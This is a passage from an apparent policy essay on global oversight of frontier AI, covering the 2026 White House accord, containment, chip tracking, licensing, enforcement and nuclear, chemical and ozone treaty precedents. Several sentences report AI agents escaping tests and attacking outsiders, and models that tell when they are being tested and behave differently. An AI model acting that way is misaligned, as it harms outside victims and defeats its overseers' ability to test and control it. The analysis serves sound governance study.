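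The voluntary White House accord of 29 September covers part of what a global overseer would do. Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

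The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that the standards for auditing still have to be developed.

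The accord provides no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could approve six companies using six different tests, and nobody would know which company's models were safest. Each company also chooses its own auditor and could replace a strict one. An overseer could fix this cheaply by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund.

An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary American scheme for reviewing certain frontier models before release. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's mandatory scheme on his first day back in office (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026). Cooperation with China on testing is at an earlier stage. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release.

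There is also a statistical reason to test together. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 runs. The chance that it behaves well throughout a test of 1,000 runs is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in every 10,000 runs on average. A country that tests it 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but customers who run it a million times can expect about 100 harmful actions. If ten countries each ran 1,000 independent tests and pooled their results, they would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. These chances hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful because models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulation.

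Pooled tests would also cover more languages. The UN-supported Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the value of local testing the day before the Bridgetown summit. allAfrica reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test run only in English could miss those failures.

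The panel assesses evidence and doesn't license or inspect anything. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. The panel's political counterpart is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the first meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Wide membership makes the forum more legitimate, but annual meetings can at most endorse a common test. Somebody else would have to design the test, keep its contents secret from the companies and change it often enough that developers can't train their models to pass.

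### Containment standards

The scientists' letter is most specific about containment. The signatories want frontier models to start out under independent oversight on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. They also want organisations that develop or test models with hacking skills to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments work on a formal regime.

This proposal closely fits the incidents of 2026. A real air gap would have stopped the AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute from attacking outsiders. Because these were tests, the operators could have disconnected the models without interrupting any customer's service.

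A standard for laboratories does nothing about misuse after release. Its protection against loss of control ends when the developer connects the model to the internet, and customers want agents that can use the internet. An air-gapped test also can't show how a model behaves online, so the developer has to guess or build an imitation of the internet, which the model may recognise as fake. The signatories say only that models should "initially" be air-gapped. It is hard to decide what evidence would justify ending the isolation, and common tests would have to supply most of that evidence.

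Air gaps also fail because engineers carry files in and out, and somebody may plug in a cable to save time. An independent inspector could check the cables before a test starts. This would be less intrusive than requiring a licence to train the model, and it would have exposed Anthropic's mistake within minutes.

The international part of the proposal is less obviously necessary. The White House accord already asks American companies to keep their models from entering other people's systems in unintended ways, and Virkkunen considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The signatories reply that voluntary commitments are not enough. That objection applies to the accord but not to the AI Act, which is binding. However, the Act has limited power over models that nobody is selling yet.

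### Inspection and chip tracking

Tests and standards cover only the models that developers disclose. To find hidden work, inspectors need something physical to look for. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose looking for chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few suppliers.

Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They could also call for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. In monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the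 chips might later replace some visits, but engineers still have to develop them.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² operations, and the coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴.

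How long would the largest unmonitored cluster take to reach the ban? An H100 has a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. Assume that it achieves half of that in practice. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second,

and reach the limit after

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's rated speed, they would need two. The table gives the times for larger clusters under the same assumptions, with California's threshold of 10²⁶ for comparison.

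| H100s | 10²² (approval needed) | 10²⁴ (banned) | 10²⁶ (California's threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

The rule of 16 protects the ban quite well, because anyone cheating would have to run a small cluster for years while everyone else's technology advanced. It works badly for the lower threshold, because in two weeks a small company could complete a run that legally requires approval, on equipment that no inspector ever sees.

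At the other end of the table, a secret data centre with 10,000 chips could complete a banned run over a long weekend. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch it, which is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site all the time. That speed also makes finding undeclared chips more important than supervising declared ones.

A cheat could also split the work among small clusters that would each look legal on their own. One hundred clusters of 16 chips, worth about $50 million together, would reach 10²⁴ operations in two weeks if they ran as efficiently as a single machine. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down a great deal, but even at a tenth of that efficiency they would finish in under five months.

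Governments now control chips to keep them from rivals, not to reassure one another. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China three days before the Shenzhen summit, including on Chinese firms that rent computing power in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules produce some of the records that a tracking system would need, but they don't stop all smuggling. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang has admitted to the US Senate that smugglers moved some of the company's chips, Folha de Pernambuco reports.

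Export limits may make chips harder to track in the future. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese manufacturers are many years behind. If they catch up, an overseer will need China's consent to track chips from a supply chain that China controls.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. An inspector who can tell what a chip is computing may also learn how a company trains its models, and a state might send inspectors partly to find that out.

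### Licensing

Inspectors can report that a laboratory is training a large model, but a licensing authority would decide in advance whether it should. Under the draft agreement, coalition authorities would approve and monitor training runs between the two thresholds. A developer would presumably have to describe the run's purpose, size and safeguards.

Licensing can address misuse, accidents and loss of control together if the authority can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1,000 developers apply and 10 of their projects are dangerous. The authority refuses nine of the dangerous projects and licenses the tenth. It also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the harmless projects, or about 50. Refusing those 50 is obviously worthwhile if the dangerous projects could kill a billion people, but not if they would only be a nuisance.

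Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on licences for the most advanced systems. They believe nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make superintelligent AI follow human values. An examiner who doesn't know what a safe design looks like can't decide whether a system should pass. The objection is strong if they are right about the state of the science, but it doesn't apply to ordinary requirements that an examiner can check today, such as a working monitor.

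In a paper of 16 November, the legal scholar Federico Fusco proposes a milder system in which developers notify a regulator in confidence when a model has serious hacking abilities, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. Biometric Update presents this as an alternative to licensing. Notification is faster than licensing because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, but this also means it can't stop a developer determined to go ahead.

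At Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued for another kind of licence, which would require companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. Governments could impose this requirement in their own markets without consent from Washington or Beijing. Like the AI Act, however, it would reach only companies that want to sell there.

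### Limits that shrink

The draft agreement bans all AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with no option for an official to license them. Scher and colleagues concede that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but consider superintelligence an exception. They also argue that the ban has to be global, since they estimate that the next competitor would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too.

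DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model.

Better algorithms erode any such limit. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through improved training methods and better data. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at the limit achieves what would have taken

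10²⁴ × rᵗ

operations at the start. Take r = 3, which is an assumption for the example. A legal run would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations after a little over four years. If the requirement only halved each year, these times would be two years and about six and a half.

The draft allows the coalition to lower the limit to compensate. At r = 3, it would have to divide the limit by 81 after four years. Sixteen H100s could reach the new limit in 18 days, so the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too. To preserve the original four-year margin, the coalition would have to monitor anyone with more than a fifth of an H100's computing power, roughly that of a high-end gaming computer. Chip tracking therefore gets harder every year and eventually extends to ordinary people.

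Scher and colleagues respond by having the coalition also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or endangers verification. It would use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Joy's proposal to relinquish certain kinds of knowledge had the same aim. Research would be much harder to police than a data centre, because an algorithm can fit on a few pages. But a ban that some researchers evaded could still help a lot, because present rates of improvement depend on thousands of paid researchers with large computers for their experiments. If most of them stopped, progress would probably slow, and the calculation above would be too pessimistic.

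Computation also matters after the main training run. According to the World Internet Conference report, refining a model further and using extra computation while it works on an answer have significantly improved performance on complex problems. The report defines frontier AI by its abilities and sets no fixed computing threshold. This definition is more sensible because a model's abilities are what make it dangerous. But nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a developer knows the size of a training run before it begins. An overseer would probably need compute thresholds to decide which projects to examine, and ability tests to decide what to do about them.

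A ban on new training would also leave existing models in place. Scher and colleagues wanted to preserve access to the AI of late 2025, which they thought was reasonably safe. If states signed the agreement now and applied the same principle, the models that broke out of their tests in the summer might remain in use. The coalition would still need containment standards for those models.

### When somebody breaks the rules

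The draft agreement lists penalties for states that refuse to cooperate, such as sanctions, visa bans and limits on chip sales. As a last resort, members would disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence.

These measures might work against a small country. They are much less likely to work against the United States or China, the two initial members of the council that would govern the agreement. If one of them cheated, only the other could seriously punish it, and the world would be back to deterrence between rivals. The one improvement over plain deterrence is that both sides would have inspectors' evidence instead of having to guess.

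How good must that evidence be? Let G be what a state gains from a secret breach that nobody discovers, L what it loses if others find out, and p the chance of discovery. A purely self-interested government is better off keeping the rules when

pL > (1 − p)G, that is, when p > G/(G + L).

If a government would gain as much by cheating as it would lose by being caught, a 50 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If success would bring lasting military dominance, worth nine times the penalty, inspectors would need to catch more than 90 per cent of breaches. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens, would see no gain in cheating, so even weak inspection would be enough. The agreement is therefore easiest to enforce among states that already share its founders' fears.

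Breaches by companies and AI agents need a faster response. In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that the buyer's ability to say "that's it" should be a condition of the sale.

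The liability rule is more useful than the switch against accidents that start abroad. A switch in Barbados would stop people there from using a model, but it wouldn't stop an agent running on a computer in California from attacking a Barbadian bank. For that, Barbados would need the company or the American government to act. A duty to pay gives the company a reason to act and corrects the externality, since foreign victims would no longer bear the cost. Collecting the money would require a court whose judgment the company's home country respects.

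An emergency shutdown already has a precedent. In June, after a report that users could bypass certain safeguards, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. The shutdown showed that a government can quickly withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own machines. It would not have worked on an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

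### What governments say they will accept

Trump gave the clearest refusal on 19 November, when he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). (Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on press pool reports, has "robust" in place of "globalist".) He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements that needed very careful management. His case rests on growth and American leadership. He did not name a particular rule or treaty that he opposed, so the speech leaves some room for the lower steps of the scale.

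Trump's government does cooperate with countries it chooses as partners. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China, had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains.

Xi Jinping told Trump the same day that their countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In his APEC remarks, Xi also described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and urged industries to use more AI. Calls for coordination suit China as it tries to loosen American limits on its chip supply, much as warnings about "globalist" rules suit the United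 States as the leader in AI, though neither motive makes a position wrong.

China has also sponsored an institution. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The number has since risen to 38, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports. The organisation's tasks, which the article lists as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint projects, do not require members to admit inspectors.

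Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. Bessent's wording also varied, from "any military decisions" to major military operations. A rule covering only major operations would let a drone choose its own targets in a skirmish. Under either wording, an officer could comply by approving each of a machine's recommendations after two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

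China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, and the dispute over chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Scher and colleagues also write that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they offer the text so that it is ready if that changes.

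Other states want to go further than the two leaders. *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (Pajhwok Afghan News, 2026) reports that in September, twenty countries and the EU called for governments to explore an international body that would set and enforce AI standards. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. She wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of computing power for countries that have none, and Guterres is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build such capacity. Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the summit's declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

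These demands are hard to reconcile with the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues let only a few states change the rules, so that the coalition can act quickly, and they expect the rest of the world to join because of what the United States and China can offer or threaten. Barbados would be subject to rules made by the American and Chinese governments instead of American companies. It would gain some protection, and possibly access to computing for permitted uses, but not the say that Mottley asked for. The agreement would allow a regional pool of chips only if inspectors monitored it, and a country that wanted to train its own large model would need permission from a council on which it had no seat.

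## What earlier attempts at international control achieved

Governments have been trying to put dangerous technologies under international control since 1946, and their record can be used to test premise 5, that an overseer could contain the dangers. The record is hard to interpret because, when the outcome was good, the overseer may have held states back, or the states may never have wanted the weapon much. So crediting the overseer requires guessing what would have happened without it.

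### The plan to own the atom

The first and boldest attempt began in January 1946, when the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal started with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, with Oppenheimer as its resident physicist. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department endorsed the board's ideas in March. The resulting document, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, found "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in a ban that relied only on inspection and policing, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*.

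The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry, from the uranium to the plants. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. When countries may legally run a certain kind of plant, inspectors have to work out what each one is for, but under this plan any such plant not run by the Authority would have been a breach, whatever its owner said. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN on 14 June, called a plant outside the Authority's control an "unambiguous danger signal" in the speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He also wanted the Authority to have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because inspectors who knew less than the cheats might not understand what they saw.

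Baruch's main addition was to insist on fixed penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Acheson's group had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which he thought was too little time for debate.

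Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants everywhere | All states ban the bomb, and existing bombs are destroyed |
| Afterwards | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | States work out how to check compliance |
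| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union, which has opened its territory while only the Americans have bombs | The United States, which has disarmed and can't tell whether others are arming |

Each order made sense to the side that proposed it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Soviet leaders could reply that a disarmed United States would still know how to make bombs, while their own scientists would have had to stop before they learnt how.

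The Soviet position shifted a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's files to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council never approved the plan, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

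Better diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and neglecting what the Soviet Union required. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Because the proposed international authority was never created, the episode is weak evidence of whether it would have worked, but better evidence of when rivals will agree to create one. The timing was bad because one power was ahead and the other was rushing to catch up, which is roughly the position of the United States and China in AI.

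### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four at the time, and more than sixty years later there are nine.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is usually credited with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member renounced nuclear weapons, gained a right to civil nuclear technology and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Much like auditors, the inspectors compare the uranium and plutonium a government declares with what they can weigh, seal and film. They aim to detect within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly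 enough for a first bomb, goes missing. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected these same methods.

Of the four newer nuclear states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country that has joined and then tested a bomb. This record is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because states that badly wanted a bomb had good reason not to join. States also had other reasons to give up or forgo the bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret programmes. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them when its security and politics changed, and joined in 1991. Kennedy's forecast was also a warning about what might happen if governments did nothing.

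The treaty probably still made a difference, because a government that can see its neighbours' nuclear accounts has less reason to build a bomb in case they build one. Kennedy warned of many more nuclear states than have emerged, but nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty.

One of the best-known failures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was in Iraq. During the 1980s, Iraq was a member in good standing and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material, while Iraqi engineers tried to enrich uranium with undeclared equipment. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, though each state may decide whether to accept it.

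The inspectors in North Korea did their job in 1992, when they took samples that did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, and the government refused. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years and then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

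By the earlier formula for deterring cheats, the chance of discovery was too low in Iraq. In North Korea, discovery was close to certain by the end, but the loss was too small. The government expected to survive any penalty the other powers were willing to impose, so better detection would not have helped.

### Germs without inspectors, gas with them

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban whole classes of weapons for all members, with no exception for the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. The biological convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation of itself.

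The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention. After signing it, the country secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but had no right to inspect it, and other countries learnt the scale of the programme only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

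Inspectors might not have caught the programme, because a vat that grows vaccine strains can also grow anthrax, and a state can destroy a stock of germs and regrow it from a vial. Negotiators had drafted an inspection scheme by 2001, but the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing legitimate defence work and trade secrets. The treaty's main achievement is a taboo against biological weapons, which no government now openly claims a right to have. But the United States had renounced its own before the treaty existed, and the state that valued them most was undeterred, so the treaty may have changed few decisions about whether to build them.

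The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the chemical weapons treaty, which has been in force since 1997. Members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors watch the destruction and visit ordinary private chemical plants. A member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Washington and Moscow had already wanted to get rid of most of their stocks, because gas is less effective against an army with masks. Without the treaty they would probably still have destroyed many of these weapons, but more slowly and with less proof.

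Syria was a harder test. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under an American-Russian deal, Syria then joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW removed the declared chemicals in less than a year, while the country was at war. But in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

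The inspectorate removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, missed or could not reach the rest, and identified the culprit but could not punish him. Even that partial success depended on a threat of bombing from outside the treaty. Still, the removal meant that nobody could use about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals on Syrians.

### The ozone treaty

The most successful attempt was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) on a fixed timetable. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation.

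The Montreal Protocol was too weak at first. It had failed to halt damage to the ozone layer by June 1990, when sixty countries met in London to revise it, Gallagher notes in a legal study. The members then agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. They have since got rid of about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org.

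Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own figures, but false reports can be detected because CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. When scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Members also may not trade controlled substances with non-members, so each new member made it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out. Every UN member state has now joined.

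In a simulation by NASA scientists, CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This probably overstates the Montreal Protocol's effect, because the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and manufacturers were developing substitutes that they could sell at a profit. But farmers won exemptions for years for the pesticide methyl bromide, whose substitutes were worse or more expensive.

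### What happens on average

All these regimes are famous, and famous cases make a poor sample. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had done and pooled the 82 stronger ones in a meta-analysis. The evidence covered 53 treaties and 199 estimates. (*Lessons for COP30* describes this as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.)

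Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by two members of the research team, Poirier and Hoffman, sets out the lessons for governments.

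These findings weaken the case for the lower steps of the scale of oversight, which consist largely of transparency. They matter less for an incident registry than it seems, because the studies examined whether a treaty made states do something they would otherwise have avoided, whereas a registry mostly gives developers information they want. Anthropic, for example, searched its records voluntarily after hearing about OpenAI's agents. The findings still apply to a treaty that limits what rivals badly want to do.

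However, the method's scores depend on the amount of data as well as on how well a treaty worked. To compare results as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a study estimates that a treaty cut a pollutant by 5 per cent, with a standard error of 2.5 points, Z is 2. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and raise Z to 4, although the treaty's effect would be the same. A low Z can therefore mean a weak treaty or a small study, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may simply lack rigorous research.

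It is also hard to compare members with non-members, because nearly every state belongs to the NPT and the chemical and ozone treaties. States also choose whether to join. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a 2019 study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, and that earlier findings varied with the treaty and the method. Choice also complicates the result on enforcement. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, and the penalties would then get credit for compliance that was easy anyway.

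Environmental treaties had no measurable effect overall, yet that average includes a great success, the Montreal Protocol, which uses trade restrictions. The findings are a good reason to distrust a treaty without penalties, but they don't show whether a well-designed AI treaty would fail.

### The argument from precedent

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in September, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü was director-general of the OPCW from 2010 to 2018 and led it through the Syrian operation.

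The argument is a sound reply to people who say that rivals never accept inspectors, since American and Russian chemical weapons depots both admitted them. But "we have governed" groups the removal of CFCs with the unfinished elimination of Syria's chemical weapons and with the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke while serving as one of its depositaries. The record on infectious disease is also mixed. Governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency, but the organisation can't punish a government that reports late. The notification rule is still a good model for an AI incident registry.

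Supporters also disagree about which precedent to copy. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, draw on other fields to propose a system centred on the UN. In a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson called for inclusive, binding rules and said that voluntary agreements between companies and a few nations were not enough. Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect and that results seemed to weaken as the number of negotiators grew. A small group may write stronger rules, but it has less claim to impose them on countries that had no part in writing them, such as Barbados.

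The nuclear comparison is the most popular, and parts of it hold. Advanced chips are the obvious counterpart of uranium, but only until a model has been trained. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs kilograms of plutonium for each bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing. Tracking chips can therefore help control who trains a powerful model, but it is much less useful for controlling who has one.

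Nuclear technology and AI both have considerable civilian value, and they differ mainly in how easily an inspector can tell civilian uses from harmful ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bombs typically need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure the enrichment level. No comparable measurement distinguishes an AI model that finds software flaws to repair them from one that finds them to break in, and the same model may do both.

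In 1946 the American government owned the country's whole nuclear industry, whereas today's frontier AI models belong to companies with secrets to protect. This difference isn't decisive, because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited private chemical plants for decades under rules that let firms shield confidential information. CFC manufacturers came to support a ban when they could sell the substitutes, which suggests that AI companies' calls for restraint may be both self-interested and useful.

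AI changes faster than nuclear weapons technology, and this difference should worry supporters of global oversight most. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk much in decades, so the IAEA can keep the same threshold. The IAEA took six years to respond to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, it would fall by a factor of 729 in six years. A treaty that took that long to draft would regulate the wrong machines by the time it took effect. The ozone treaty is a better model for keeping pace because its members can tighten the timetable for substances already on the list without ratifying a new agreement.

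There is also much less time to react. Baruch worried about a warning of only 12 months, and the IAEA allows itself about a month. By the earlier figures, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could finish a banned training run in 2.3 days.

### Where control has worked

The successes had several things in common, and AI has some of them.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt | AI |
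|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers can measure something physical | Plutonium, chemical stockpiles, CFCs in the air | Biological weapons | Yes for chips, no for finished models |
| States lose little by complying | CFCs once substitutes existed, most chemical weapons | The Soviet bomb project in 1946 | Yes for safer testing, no for limits on ability |
| Cheating or staying out is costly | Trade rules in the ozone treaty | North Korea | Hardly at all so far |
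| The strongest states take part | Chemical disarmament, the ozone treaty | Biological inspections after 2001 | In talks, but not in binding rules |
| There is time to act on a breach | The ozone treaty | No clear case yet | Very little for a large training run |

Two countries hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, an advantage for international control that the table leaves out. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts China's share at 15 per cent. The American share is about 75 per cent, so an agreement between the two governments could cover about nine-tenths of the total. They have already made a narrow agreement, in November 2024, not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

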